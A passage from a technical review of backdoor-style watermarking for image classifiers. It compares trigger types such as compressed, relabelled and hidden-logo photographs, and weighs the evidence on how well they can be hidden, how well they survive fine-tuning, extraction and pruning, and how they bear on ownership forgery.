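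5. The inverse transform turns the rounded numbers back into pixels. The owner then reassembles the blocks and restores the usual colour format.

For a block with pixel values f(i, j), the strength of the wave with frequencies u and v is

F(u, v) = a(u) a(v) Σᵢ Σⱼ f(i, j) cos[(2i + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2j + 1)vπ/16]

where i, j, u and v run from 0 to 7, and a is √(1/8) for a frequency of zero and 1/2 for all others. The rounded strength is

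F′(u, v) = round(F(u, v) / Q(u, v)) × Q(u, v)

where Q is the step. Yang and colleagues take the steps from the standard table for JPEG, the common image format, and adjust them for a quality setting between 0 and 100. They use 90, which makes each step a fifth of the value in the table.

The standard brightness table has 16 for a block's overall level and 99 for its finest wave, so the steps at quality 90 are 3.2 and 19.8. If a block has a value of 7 for both, the overall level becomes 6.4, because 7 / 3.2 rounds to 2, and the finest wave disappears, because 7 / 19.8 rounds to 0. The finest wave disappears whenever its strength is below 9.9, and losing a wave that weak changes no pixel by more than about 2.4 levels.

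The triggers contain no logo or added pattern for a person to find. They all lack some detail, but which detail is missing depends on the photograph. The owner makes them from 10% of the training data, or 5,000 photographs on CIFAR-10, and gives them all one preset label. The running example uses far fewer triggers, only 100 abstract images. The marked networks returned the preset label for at least 99.7% of triggers on all four datasets, and lost 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images.

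Li, Hu and colleagues expected a larger change to make a watermark more effective. Yang and colleagues found that stronger compression didn't noticeably raise the success rate, so they chose a high quality setting to keep the change small. A faint signal may have been enough because there were many triggers and they all shared one label, whereas the hidden-logo network had to learn a separate random label for each source image.

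### What the ComMark tests cover

Yang and colleagues list manual inspection as a threat to ownership verification, along with binary classifiers that separate triggers from ordinary images. But they tested only the two general outlier detectors, which flagged neither ComMark triggers nor abstract art.

The result is therefore weak evidence about concealment. The two methods also flagged at most 1% of hidden-logo triggers on any dataset. They flagged none on CIFAR-10, where Lee and colleagues' detector caught about 79% of the hidden-logo triggers that Lee's team had made.

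As with some visible triggers, a detection rate of zero suggests that ComMark triggers differ from ordinary photographs, because the same methods flag ordinary photographs fairly often. The marked network provides more direct evidence of a difference. On CIFAR-10, it gave the preset label to every compressed photograph while classifying 88.1% of ordinary photographs correctly. An unmarked network gave the preset label to only 9.5% of the compressed photographs. An image classifier can therefore learn to separate compressed photographs from ordinary ones, at least when its training includes many labelled examples of both.

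That doesn't give Eve a working filter. The stolen network outputs an object class, such as "truck", without indicating whether it recognised a truck or a trigger. But an adversary who knows the method could make compressed examples, as Li, Hu and colleagues assumed for the hidden logo. Yang and colleagues don't report how well a classifier trained on such examples would do. They also don't test Lee and colleagues' autoencoder method or a detector based on the frequency spectrum.

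The spectrum results for backdoor triggers don't show whether software would detect ComMark's triggers. Zeng and colleagues' detector learned mainly from alterations that add fine, high-frequency detail, so it could miss images from which ComMark has removed such detail. The smooth patterns are a closer comparison, and a detector did learn to recognise them from examples, but they too were added to the image.

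The model's answers are another possible clue that has not been tested, as they are for logo triggers that share a label. An operator reviewing stored queries might notice that the model had classified an unusual number of unrelated photographs as trucks, even if each photograph looked normal.

How well ComMark triggers escape detection would also depend on the images customers send. Many cameras and websites save photographs as JPEGs, so missing fine detail would be common at some services, and a filter that flagged every compressed photograph would produce many false alarms there. Missing detail would be much less common at a service that normally receives uncompressed images, such as some scientific or medical ones. The tests on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and faces don't compare these situations, so the false alarm rate in practice is unknown.

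## Can an unaltered image serve as a trigger?

Software can learn to recognise hidden logos and other faint changes because they follow some regular pattern. An owner can avoid leaving this clue by using an ordinary, unaltered photograph, perhaps of a frog, as the trigger. Only its preset label, such as "truck", is then secret.

If the owner draws these photographs at random from the kind of images that customers send, no test of the image alone can find them. Li, Wang and Zhu describe the operator's task with Bayes' rule. The probability that a query x is a trigger is

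P(trigger | x) = p × P(x | trigger) / [p × P(x | trigger) + (1 − p) × P(x | ordinary)]

where p is the share of triggers among all queries. If triggers and ordinary queries have the same distribution, P(x | trigger) equals P(x | ordinary) for every image, and the whole expression reduces to p. With 100 triggers among 100,000 queries, every image has the same 0.1% chance of being a trigger, whatever it shows.

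A filter that looks only at images would then flag triggers and ordinary queries at the same rate. To reduce Alice's count from 99 matches to 21, Eve would have to give random answers to about 88% of all queries. This would reduce the accuracy of a ten-class service from 93% to about 20%.

An unaltered image can still be easy to spot if customers normally send a different kind of image. For example, a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image of a frog would stand out at a service whose customers upload large phone photos.

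### Relabelled photographs and exponential weighting

In 2019, Namba and Sakuma proposed using relabelled photographs as triggers to counter operators who repair suspicious images. They choose training images at random and change only the labels, so repair software has no logo to remove.

The owner still has to make the false labels last, since everything else the network has learned about frogs favours the answer "frog". Namba and Sakuma's training method, exponential weighting, makes the network depend mainly on its largest parameters. In each layer, it replaces a parameter w with

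w′ = w × exp(T|w|) / exp(T × max|w|)

where max|w| is the largest absolute value in the layer and T sets the strength of the effect. If T is 2 and the largest value is 1, a parameter of 1 stays the same, 0.5 shrinks to about 0.18, and 0.1 shrinks to about 0.017. The network learns the triggers in this form, so it has to store them in its large parameters. A thief who deletes or slightly changes the small ones then affects little that the network uses.

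When Lee and colleagues reproduced the method, the marked networks returned every preset label on all five datasets. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.84 percentage points.

### Margin-based watermarking

A decision boundary separates the inputs that a network puts in one class from those it puts in another. After ordinary training on a frog labelled "truck", the "truck" region may extend only slightly around that image. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking* with a small synthetic example, in which relabelled triggers end up as outliers close to the boundary.

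Their method moves the boundary further away. They take 100 CIFAR-10 photographs that are not in the training set and give each a random wrong label. During training, a program searches around each trigger x for the small change δ that most weakens the preset label t. The network then learns to answer t there as well. Training minimises

L(ordinary images) + λ × average over triggers of max ℓ(h(x + δ), t)

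where L and ℓ measure the error of the network h, λ sets the weight of the watermark, and δ may change each colour value by at most 5 levels out of 255. These altered versions exist only during training. At verification, the owner sends the original photograph.

The marked network returned all 100 preset labels, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 87.8%, compared with 93.1% for a network trained on relabelled photographs in the usual way. A likely reason is that the marked network must classify a whole neighbourhood of frog-like images as trucks.

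Each photograph has nine possible wrong labels, so the 100 photographs can be labelled in 9¹⁰⁰ ways. Kim and colleagues argue that this makes the trigger set hard to identify. The number of labellings rules out guessing the whole set, but a query filter only has to detect individual triggers as they arrive.

### DAWN: altered answers to a copier's own queries

An owner can also use images that the copier supplies. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach against model extraction. The owner's service gives wrong answers to a few of the copier's queries, and the copier unknowingly adds the watermark to the new model by training on all the answers.

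For each query, the service computes a keyed hash, a 256-bit number that looks random to anyone without the owner's secret key. To alter a fraction r of its answers, the service reads the first 128 bits as a number and changes the answer if that number is below r × 2¹²⁸. The other 128 bits determine how the service shuffles the class probabilities to produce a wrong answer. The same image always gets the same answer, so customers who pool their queries see no contradictions.

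Someone copying the model might still send two almost identical frog images and discard both if the model's answers differ. Szyller and colleagues therefore suggest hashing a coarse description of the image from inside the owner's model instead of the exact pixels. They tested this separately on handwritten digits and did not use it in their main experiments.

Szyller and colleagues calculate that the service needs to give only 109 wrong answers, or 0.11%, when someone copies a CIFAR-10 model with 100,000 queries. Across six models, the share ranged from 0.03% to 0.43%. Honest customers get wrong answers at the same rate because the service cannot tell them from copiers.

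DAWN's triggers have a weakness at verification that other unaltered photographs may not have, because the copier already holds them in its training data. It can suspect any query that matches a stored image, even if it doesn't know which answers were false. Szyller and colleagues reply that the owner can send slightly noisy versions, which would take over seven seconds each to compare with 100,000 stored images. That figure comes from one search method on 2019 hardware, and a noisy trigger is no longer an unaltered image.

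### Labels from a hash chain

Most schemes that tie triggers to an owner start from a secret key and generate the images from it, which leaves a pattern. Li, Wang and Zhu reverse the order. Their owner starts with ordinary training images and uses a hash function to turn each one into a code. The labels then come from the codes, in a chain:

- The label of the first image is L(key, c₁), where c₁ is its code and L is a function that outputs a class.
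- The value b₂ = h(key, c₁) carries over to the second image, where h is a one-way hash function.
- Every later image n gets the label L(bₙ, cₙ) and passes on bₙ₊₁ = h(bₙ, cₙ).

A toy version with two-digit numbers shows how this works. Let the key be 42, let h(a, b) be the last two digits of 7a + 3b, and let L(a, b) be the last digit of a + b. The classes are numbered from 0 (airplane) to 9 (truck), in CIFAR-10's usual order.

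| Image | Code | Value carried in | Sum | Preset label | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 17 | 42 (the key) | 59 | 9, truck | 45 |
| Deer | 63 | 45 | 108 | 8, ship | 04 |
| Dog | 26 | 04 | 30 | 0, airplane | not needed |

If the owner swaps the order of the frog and the deer, the deer is labeled "dog", the frog "airplane" and the dog "ship". Each label depends on the image, the key and all the images before it. A real scheme uses long codes and functions that nobody can run backwards. About one label in ten will be correct by chance, so an independently trained model also matches about 10% of the triggers.

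The owner then hashes the codes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one number remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. The number of images must be a power of two, so the toy example needs a fourth. If that image has the code 71, the pairs hash to 08 and 95, which together hash to 41. The owner publishes the key (42) and the final number (41) in advance.

During verification, the owner submits the images in random order and reveals the correct order only after a third party has recorded the answers. Eve may know the published key, and if the images arrived in order, she could use it to compute each expected label and treat a query as a trigger when the stolen model gave that label.

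### What a wrong label gives away

In Li, Wang and Zhu's classifier tests, the CAScore bound for their reverse scheme was 0.99, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.505. The theory predicts this result for classifiers that see only images.

The exponential-weighting triggers did less well in Lee and colleagues' autoencoder test, where guessing would score 50%. The last row shows how much more often the detector flagged triggers than ordinary images.

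| | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62.5% | 85.5% | 78.0% | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| Difference in flagging rate, in points | 25 | 71 | 56 | 11 | 64 |

Lee and colleagues call the method robust to detection because its images come from the same distribution as the training data, but the traffic-sign watermark counts as vulnerable under their own 85% rule.

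The wrong label most likely exposed the triggers, because the detector redrew each image with the autoencoder for the class the model predicted. On traffic signs, an autoencoder trained on only one sign probably redraws any other badly. On TinyImageNet, the autoencoders had few training images and may have redrawn even the right class poorly. With about 100 triggers, the 55.5% there could also be due to chance. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the test with a single autoencoder for all classes, which would have shown how much of the difference came from the label.

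Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) provide further evidence for this explanation in *Reliable Model Watermarking*. They put a filter with a separate outlier detector for each class in front of several watermarked networks. The success rate of margin-based triggers fell from about 100% to 75.2% on CIFAR-10, 62.8% on CIFAR-100 and 36.0% on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 4 to 7 points. The success rate of Zhu and colleagues' own triggers, which are realistic synthetic pictures with correct labels, fell by 6 to 8 points, about as much as accuracy on ordinary images.

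Namba and Sakuma had already used the model's answer to detect older triggers. One of their tests measures how much an autoencoder changes the image, and another measures how much the model's answer changes when it is given the redrawn image. They set each test to flag about 5% of ordinary images. For CIFAR-10 photographs with a grey heart added, the image test caught 9% and the answer test caught 97%. A false label memorised for one exact photograph might also disappear after redrawing, so the claim that relabelled photographs are undetectable holds only for tests of the image itself.

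Tests that use the answers can fail. Szyller and colleagues tried sorting training images by how a trained network processes them internally. The method found 67 of 250 DAWN triggers (26.8%) and wrongly discarded 26.4% of the correctly labelled images. Discarding a quarter of the data at random would have worked about as well.

Eve could notice the stolen model's wrong answers if she had another classifier to check them against. But if she used that classifier's answer whenever the two disagreed, her service would always return the other classifier's answer, and the stolen model would add nothing.

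Partial detection also leaves the owner with good evidence. If false alarms were rare in Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the detector caught about 56% of the triggers, which would leave Alice with about 49 matches out of 100. She may need far fewer than 21 matches if all her labels are wrong. An unmarked model with 93% accuracy gives any particular wrong label less than 1% of the time on average. At that rate, requiring six matches keeps the risk of a false accusation below one in a thousand. The unmarked model in Kim and colleagues' test matched none of the 100 preset labels.

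### Why the claim needs a prior commitment

An ordinary photograph has no connection to the model's owner, so a false claim of ownership is easy to construct. A CIFAR-10 model with 93% accuracy misclassifies about 700 of the 10,000 standard test photographs. Oscar, the counterfeiter, could send it all 10,000, pick 100 of its mistakes and present them as his triggers, with the model's answers as his preset labels. The model would then match all 100 labels, even though he had never trained it. *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* (2024) lists the lack of a verifiable link to the owner among the weaknesses of trigger sets in general.

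These triggers therefore require a prior commitment. In the scheme of Adi and colleagues, as Boenisch describes it, the owner commits to each image and label before embedding the watermark. Poursiami and colleagues still require this in 2026, and suggest putting a dated hash on a public ledger. DAWN needs a separate commitment for each customer, because each customer receives different wrong answers, and the owner updates that commitment as the customer's queries accumulate.

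The hash chain still needs a commitment. Without one, Oscar could try photographs for each position in the chain until the chain's label matched the model's prediction. With ten classes, this would take about ten attempts per image, or roughly 1,000 queries for 100 triggers. Most of those labels would be correct, which a judge might notice. Using only wrong labels would take about 140 attempts per image, which is still feasible. If Oscar must publish the root of his Merkle tree before he sees the model, he can't choose images to fit its predictions. The chance that an unrelated ten-class model then matches all N labels is 10⁻ᴺ.

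Li, Wang and Zhu also describe a fraud that a date alone cannot expose. Oscar publishes a commitment to some triggers before Alice releases her model, but he trains no model himself. Eve later steals Alice's model and adds a program that recognises Oscar's images and returns his preset labels. When Alice accuses Eve, Oscar claims the model by showing that his commitment has the earlier date and that the model labels all his triggers as he specified. Li, Wang and Zhu's reverse scheme does not prevent this fraud.

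A judge who could examine Eve's model without the added program would find that it had never learned Oscar's triggers. DAWN also requires a dated hash of the claimant's own model, so Oscar would at least need to have a model.

### One exception at a time

Unlike logo triggers, relabelled photographs have no common feature that a network could learn as a rule. Szyller and colleagues conclude that the network learns "individual exceptions", because the triggers are scattered among ordinary images in its internal representation. This helps concealment, since finding one trigger doesn't help anyone find the others. However, the owner cannot make new triggers after training and loses every trigger exposed in a dispute.

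Learning separate exceptions also takes longer. A small network for handwritten digits needed 100 passes through the data to become accurate with 250 exceptions, compared with 10 without a watermark.

The loss of accuracy is usually small. In Li, Wang and Zhu's tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.64% with 25 relabelled images and 92.49% with 100. Networks with 100 altered triggers, such as noise or stamps, scored between 92.40% and 92.47%. The researchers regard the loss as negligible for large modern networks.

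### Are the marked models easier to fool?

Zhu and colleagues argue that memorised wrong labels cause a kind of harm that accuracy on ordinary images does not measure. They believe these labels create shortcuts from one class to another, which an attacker can find and use in an evasion attack, where a small change to an image makes the model misclassify it.

The experiment used two attacks on Imagenette. One applies the same change of up to 200 pixels to every image, and the other tailors a change of up to 50 pixels to each image. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The triggers in the two pattern watermarks share an added mark.

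| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Same change for all images | Change tailored to each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 98.3% | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| Margin-based, relabelled images | 89.8% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| Pattern watermark (EWE) | 95.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Pattern watermark (RS) | 97.2% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Correctly labelled hard images | 98.0% | 2.5% | 21.2% |

The margin-based model was easier to fool than the unmarked one, but much harder than either pattern model. An owner who switches from a logo to relabelled photographs may therefore make the model harder to fool.

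Zhu and colleagues think the table understates the harm, because margin training resembles a standard defence against such attacks. When they applied that defence to both the marked and unmarked models, the marked one remained weaker. They also computed a pattern from the mislabelled images that fooled the marked model far more often than random noise did. That comparison is less convincing, since computed patterns generally fool networks better than noise does. A pattern computed the same way for an unmarked network would have been a better control. The experiments did not include exponential weighting or the reverse scheme, so the size of the effect for those methods is unknown.

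Li and Wang, who helped develop the reverse scheme, also worked on *Reliable Model Watermarking*, which rejects the use of wrong labels altogether. It instead uses an image generator to make pictures that clearly show their class but that ordinary classifiers get wrong. The owner trains the model to classify these pictures correctly and can then identify a copy because it also gets them right, while other models do not.

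This approach could lead to false accusations against a model that is simply good at hard images. Namba and Sakuma raised that objection in 2019 to an older watermark built on correctly labelled hard images. Zhu and colleagues respond by subtracting the model's accuracy on a control set of similar images that the marked model gets wrong. Unmarked models then scored between −1% and 0.2%. But the triggers are synthetic, and the filter in their tests was trained only on ordinary images, so it is unclear whether a filter trained on examples from the same generator would recognise them.

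## What does concealment cost in robustness?

Papers on trigger sets often present concealment and robustness as a trade-off. In *ComMark*, for example, Yang and colleagues write that word triggers and joined photographs resist removal but are easy to see, while hidden logos and relabelled photographs are hard to see but fragile. If this were generally true, hiding the triggers would make a watermark less robust. Some experiments support this, but others contradict it.

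### Why a faint signal might be lost

Concealment most clearly reduces robustness when the operator processes each query before the model sees it. Suppose a trigger carries a secret pattern that randomly raises or lowers each pixel by two levels. Halving the picture's width and height averages every four pixels into one, which reduces the pattern's typical strength from two levels to one. JPEG compression at quality 50 rounds the strength of the finest wave in each 8 by 8 block to a multiple of 99, so any such wave weaker than 49.5 disappears, and the pattern contributes only about 2. A printed word with strokes three pixels wide and 100 levels brighter than the background would remain readable after both steps.

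But a visible signal can be just as fragile. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels is easy to see, but it adds only about 20 to the finest wave. In a smooth area, the same compression would erase that wave about 99% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that noise triggers withstood cropping and rotation but failed after JPEG compression or added noise.

A thief can also fine-tune the stolen model, which means training it further on ordinary images. None of these contains a trigger, so nothing corrects the network if it drifts away from the preset answers. Lee and colleagues measured how far triggers lie from the decision boundary on CIFAR-10 by finding how large a change was needed to change the network's answer from the preset label. Noise triggers and unrelated images, which survived fine-tuning best, were further from the boundary than the two kinds that survived worst. *Probabilistically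 Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* describes relabelled photographs as lying close to the boundary in copied models, which puts them at a disadvantage under fine-tuning.

In model extraction, the copier trains a new network that has never seen a trigger. If none of the copier's queries contains the word "TEST", the new network has no direct way to learn the response to it, however bold the letters are. In *DeepTracer*, Yang and colleagues found that abstract art activates different parts of a network from ordinary photographs. They argue that a copy trained on ordinary-looking queries therefore doesn't learn the response to such triggers, which would make looking unlike the model's normal inputs a weakness.

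### Fine-tuning and extraction in the same test

Lee and colleagues attacked all these triggers in the same way. For fine-tuning, they trained the stolen model for ten passes on half of the test images, plus images from another collection that the model had labelled. For extraction, they trained a new network from scratch on the same kind of data. The table shows the watermark success rate on CIFAR-10. Wherever it fell below 80%, the model had lost at most five percentage points of accuracy, so it was still useful to a thief.

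| Trigger | Preset labels | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning by an attacker who knows the method | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | one | 99% | 4% | 4% |
| Unrelated image | one | 99% | 17% | 95% |
| Abstract art | varied | 60% | 54% | 24% |
| Added word | varied | 25% | 27% | 2% |
| Hidden logo | varied | 20% | 21% | 13% |
| Message mark | varied | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Relabelled photograph (exponential weighting) | varied | 1% | 2% | 2% |

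Visibility alone doesn't explain how well a trigger survives fine-tuning. Noise scored 99% afterward and hidden logos 20%, but the word, which anyone can read, did hardly better than the hidden logos. The two triggers at 99% are both visible, but each also uses a single preset label, which Lee and colleagues think makes the watermark harder to remove. They recommend using a single label with images from the ordinary training distribution, so they evidently don't think an owner has to choose between concealment and robustness.

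Visible triggers were also unreliable on other datasets. After fine-tuning, noise triggers succeeded 6% of the time on MNIST and 0.4% on TinyImageNet, and word triggers succeeded 0.4% of the time on traffic signs. Only unrelated images stayed above 92% on all five datasets.

Extraction removed the word and noise watermarks from CIFAR-10 as thoroughly as the invisible ones. The hidden logo's 13% is slightly higher than the 2% and 4% for the word and noise watermarks, but it is close to the 10% expected by chance.

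A low success rate can still be good evidence if the owner has enough triggers. The original hidden-logo method used 500 on CIFAR-10, so a 20% success rate after fine-tuning would give the owner 100 matches. An unmarked model with a one-in-ten chance of matching each trigger would reach 100 about twice in a hundred billion tries. After extraction, the owner would have about 63 matches, which an unmarked model would reach about three times in a hundred. Fine-tuning therefore weakened the hidden logo but did not destroy its value as evidence, as extraction did.

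Knowing the watermarking method helped the attacker more against noise triggers than against any other kind. The attacker trained autoencoders to produce imitation triggers, then retrained the stolen model to give these imitations random labels. This reduced the success rate of noise triggers from 99% to 4%. The imitations of word triggers were poor, and the attack worked no better against word triggers than ordinary fine-tuning.

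Pruning showed no trade-off between concealment and robustness. Lee and colleagues deleted up to 80% of the smallest parameters in the networks' fully connected layers and reported each trigger's lowest success rate while the loss of accuracy stayed under five points. On CIFAR-10, that rate was above 99% for all seven triggers in the table.

Robustness also depends on how the owner trains the model. Adi and colleagues found in 2018 that triggers included from the start of training survived fine-tuning at least as well as triggers added to a finished network. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* reports that training again on the original data, without the triggers, can restore a watermark weakened by fine-tuning if the parameters have not moved far. An owner can't retrain Eve's copy, but could use this method on a model that a licensed customer has fine-tuned and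 returned.

### Visible triggers that fail, and ones that last

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, measured robustness by how often an ownership claim would succeed. They trained 20 unmarked models and 20 marked ones for each method, and attacked the marked ones using a fifth of the training data. They set the threshold so that at most one of the 20 unmarked models would pass. The table shows how many attacked models still passed on CIFAR-10. In distillation, the attacker trains a new model to imitate the stolen one's outputs.

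| Trigger | Accuracy before attack (unmarked: 94.6%) | Pass after fine-tuning | Pass after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or logo | 94.2% | 5% | 10% |
| Abstract art | 94.1% | 20% | 20% |
| Pattern watermark (EWE) | 91.5% | 60% | 80% |
| Two photographs joined | 76.9% | 100% | 100% |

People can see all four kinds of trigger, yet the pass rates range from 5% to 100%. After fine-tuning, the logo trigger's pass rate is 5%, which is no higher than the rate allowed for unmarked models. With 20 runs, one model changes the pass rate by five percentage points, so small differences mean little.

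One result in the same paper doesn't fit its description of logos as extremely fragile. When the attackers removed little-used parts of the network and then fine-tuned it, the logo watermark passed in all 20 runs. It passed in only one after fine-tuning alone. The fine-tuning settings must therefore matter a great deal.

Hu and colleagues attribute the differences in the table to how closely each trigger is tied to the main task. If triggers and ordinary images have nothing in common, a network can lose its response to the triggers without getting worse at the main task. The last two methods in the table train the network to use the same features for both, so an attacker who removes the watermark also damages performance on the main task.

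They argue that this connection has to cost accuracy when the owner sees only labels. Let Ŷ be the predicted label, Y the true one, W the preset one, and C the number of classes. Then

I(Ŷ; W | Y) ≤ log C − I(Ŷ; Y)

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With ten classes, a label can carry at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If the model always gives the true label, it uses all 3.3 bits and has none left for the watermark.

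The bound is correct, but it applies only to the triggers. A model can misclassify 100 triggers and still classify everything else correctly, as the model in the running example nearly did. Accuracy falls when the network also applies the false labels to ordinary images. Hu and colleagues rotated 250 photographs from a single class and gave them all the same wrong label. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points, about what a ten-class model would lose by misclassifying the entire class.

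Fine-tuning reduced that watermark's success rate from 95% to 10%, the chance level. With random labels, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, and the success rate after fine-tuning was 16%. A single shared label therefore does not guarantee robustness, although Lee and colleagues recommend it.

The large accuracy loss attributed to joined photographs is also in doubt. Hu and colleagues measured a loss of 17.7 points, but *ComMark* and *DeepTracer* each report less than one point for the same method on CIFAR-10.

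### How far to trust near-perfect survival

In *ComMark*, Yang and colleagues make the strongest claim that a trigger can be both invisible and robust. They compared their triggers, which are compressed photographs, with other triggers after several extraction attacks. In distillation, the copier has images like the original training data, while in the Knockoff attack the copier uses public images from elsewhere. Each cell gives the copy's watermark success rate, then its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, both in percent.

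| Trigger | Distillation | Knockoff | Knockoff, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | 15 / 69 | 21 / 53 | 15 / 40 |
| Added noise | 8 / 50 | 15 / 58 | 43 / 30 |
| Abstract art | 57 / 52 | 74 / 43 | 40 / 31 |
| Two photographs joined | 94 / 14 | 97 / 36 | 90 / 17 |
| Hidden logo | 11 / 27 | 18 / 32 | 13 / 34 |
| Relabelled photograph (margin-based) | 13 / 60 | 13 / 47 | 11 / 29 |
| Compressed photograph (ComMark) | 95 / 63 | 99 / 72 | 94 / 54 |

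An invisible trigger did best overall, and the word trigger did only slightly better than the hidden logo. But when all triggers share one preset label, a high success rate can be misleading, because a broken copy of the model that puts every image in that class would score 100% on the triggers without having learned the watermark.

One of the paper's tests looks like an example. The copier used a different network design and queried the CIFAR-10 model with CIFAR-100 images. The copies of the abstract-art and noise models both had an accuracy of exactly 10.00%, which is what a ten-class model scores if it gives every image the same label. The success rate was 10% for the abstract-art triggers, which have varied labels, and 95% for the noise triggers, which all share one label.

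A simple limit shows which results escape this doubt. The preset class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images. If a copy puts a share q of all images in that class, at most a tenth of all images can be correct answers there, so its accuracy A is at most 1 − q + 0.1. Therefore

q ≤ 1.1 − A

Copies of the models watermarked with compressed photographs showed a real response to compression. The six extraction attacks on CIFAR-10 produced copies with accuracies from 40% to 72%. The copy with 72% accuracy could have put at most 38% of ordinary images in the preset class, even if all its errors fell there, but it put 99% of the triggers in that class. For the copy with 40% accuracy, the limit is 70%, and its success rate was 93%. The two CIFAR-100 copies made with Knockoff also responded to compression, with success rates of about 99% at accuracies of 48% and 31%.

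Other rows fail this check. For joined photographs, the copy with 14% accuracy could have put up to 96% of ordinary images in the preset class, more than its 94% success rate. On traffic signs, the copies of the noise model had success rates of 92% to 100% but accuracies below 5%. The compressed-photograph copies made with Knockoff on traffic signs had a success rate of 100% but accuracies of 4.7% and 3.7%. On faces, the noise copies had accuracies below 3%. These results provide almost no evidence about robustness, and models this inaccurate would be useless to a thief.

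An owner can guard against this error by also sending the suspected model the original, uncompressed photographs. If the model puts those in the preset class as often as it does the triggers, the trigger results are not evidence of a watermark.

The comparison is also uneven because Knockoff's copies differed widely in accuracy. All the marked CIFAR-10 models began with about 88% accuracy, but the copy of the model marked with compressed photographs reached 72%, and the copy of the one marked with the hidden logo reached only 32%. A copy that learns little of the main task may also learn little of the watermark.

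*DeepTracer* gives a fairer comparison for the older triggers because the copied models were more accurate. After Knockoff on CIFAR-10, the copies were about 80% accurate, and the trigger success rate was 8% for words and 13% for noise, both near chance, compared with 22% for margin-based relabelled photographs, 44% for abstract art and 57% for unrelated images. The same group developed both ComMark and DeepTracer, but Lee and colleagues found the same failure independently.

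The evidence on fine-tuning is weaker. Compressed-photograph triggers kept a success rate of 98.1% on CIFAR-10, but the attack changed only the network's last layer, which the *DeepTracer* experiments show damages a watermark less than updating every layer. When 90% of the smallest parameters were deleted, the success rate stayed above 95%, while the other methods' rates fell below 50%.

### Image processing and accidental triggers

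ComMark's robustness to image processing depends partly on training. In each pass, the owner applies ten kinds of processing, including cropping, blurring and two compression formats, to half the images. Processed triggers keep the preset label, and processed ordinary photographs keep their true labels. The network therefore learns to recognise triggers after processing and not to mistake the processing itself for a trigger.

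The table shows both effects on CIFAR-10, first without this training and then with it. The last column is the false-trigger rate, the share of processed ordinary photographs that the model assigns the preset label. An unmarked model would assign that label to about 10% of them.

| Processing | Triggers still recognised | Ordinary photographs given the preset label |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 98.7% → 99.9% | 17.3% → 10.3% |
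| Added noise | 99.8% → 100% | 29.9% → 9.7% |
| Blur | 83.2% → 98.8% | 15.7% → 10.3% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 100% → 100% | 34.9% → 16.5% |
| JPEG2000 compression | 82.6% → 95.3% | 35.0% → 14.5% |
| WebP compression | 55.8% → 88.6% | 28.0% → 19.0% |

WebP compression removed almost half of the responses without the training, as one would expect of a faint signal, and about a ninth with it. But the test used the same processing as the training, so the results don't show how well the watermark would survive an unfamiliar method. The rival watermarks also seem not to have had this training, which gives ComMark an advantage unrelated to compressed triggers.

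The false triggers that remain would affect customers. With a rate of 19% for WebP images, roughly one in ten pictures from the other classes would get the preset label because of the file format.

Ordinary JPEG files could be a much bigger problem, because the trigger is JPEG-style compression at quality 90. Yang and colleagues tested six other kinds of processing as possible false triggers and found that only their JPEG compression set off the watermark reliably, with a success rate above 99%. They present this as evidence that the trigger is unique, but a customer who saves a photograph at quality 90 may create a trigger without knowing it.

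If half of a service's images triggered the watermark, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 classes would fall from 88% to about 49%. The operator would soon notice, and so would the owner's customers, because the original model behaves the same way.

Resizing may prevent this, because most services shrink a photograph to the model's input size, which breaks up the 8 by 8 blocks left by JPEG compression. The face experiments are also somewhat reassuring. Face photographs collected from the web are usually JPEGs, and the marked model classified them almost as well as an unmarked one (51.8% against 52.4% accuracy). The risk is greatest where customers upload JPEGs already at the model's input size. Yang and colleagues did not test this case, or say whether a model trained at quality 90 also responds to other quality settings.

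JPEG triggers also make forgery easy. Oscar needs no secret to compress a photograph, so the owner would depend entirely on a prior commitment. But Eve can't protect herself by saving every query as a JPEG of the same quality, because that would turn her customers' images into triggers too.

### Hiding knowledge of the trigger, or tying it to the task

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, treat removal as a game in which the owner knows the trigger and the attacker does not. The attacker has to guess which neurons, the network's internal units, carry the watermark. Deleting more of them weakens the watermark but also costs accuracy. If the attacker deletes a share k of the neurons, the model predicts a success rate of at most

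W₀ × exp(−ak) + ε

where W₀ is the success rate before the attack, ε is a part that the attacker cannot remove, and a measures how quickly pruning destroys the rest. The value of a is higher when the attacker can locate the watermark well, and lower when the trigger is complex.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, deleting 5% of the neurons in one layer reduced the success rate from 90.39% to 85.04% and accuracy from 79.47% to 78.85%. With the measured value of a, about 1.25, the formula predicts a success rate of 84.9%, close to the measured rate. The researchers calculated that the attacker's best choice was to delete about 2% of the neurons, which lowered the success rate by only about two points. Pruning combined with a little fine-tuning, using one clean image per class, left a success rate of 86.16%. These attacks are mild, and an owner could easily prove a claim after any of them.

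The trigger in this experiment was a visible square, five pixels wide, in the corner of the picture. The owner can keep the square secret only until the first verification query reaches the operator, and the game doesn't include that query. Lee and colleagues' results suggest how much could change after it, since an attacker who knew only the general method reduced noise triggers from 99% to 4%.

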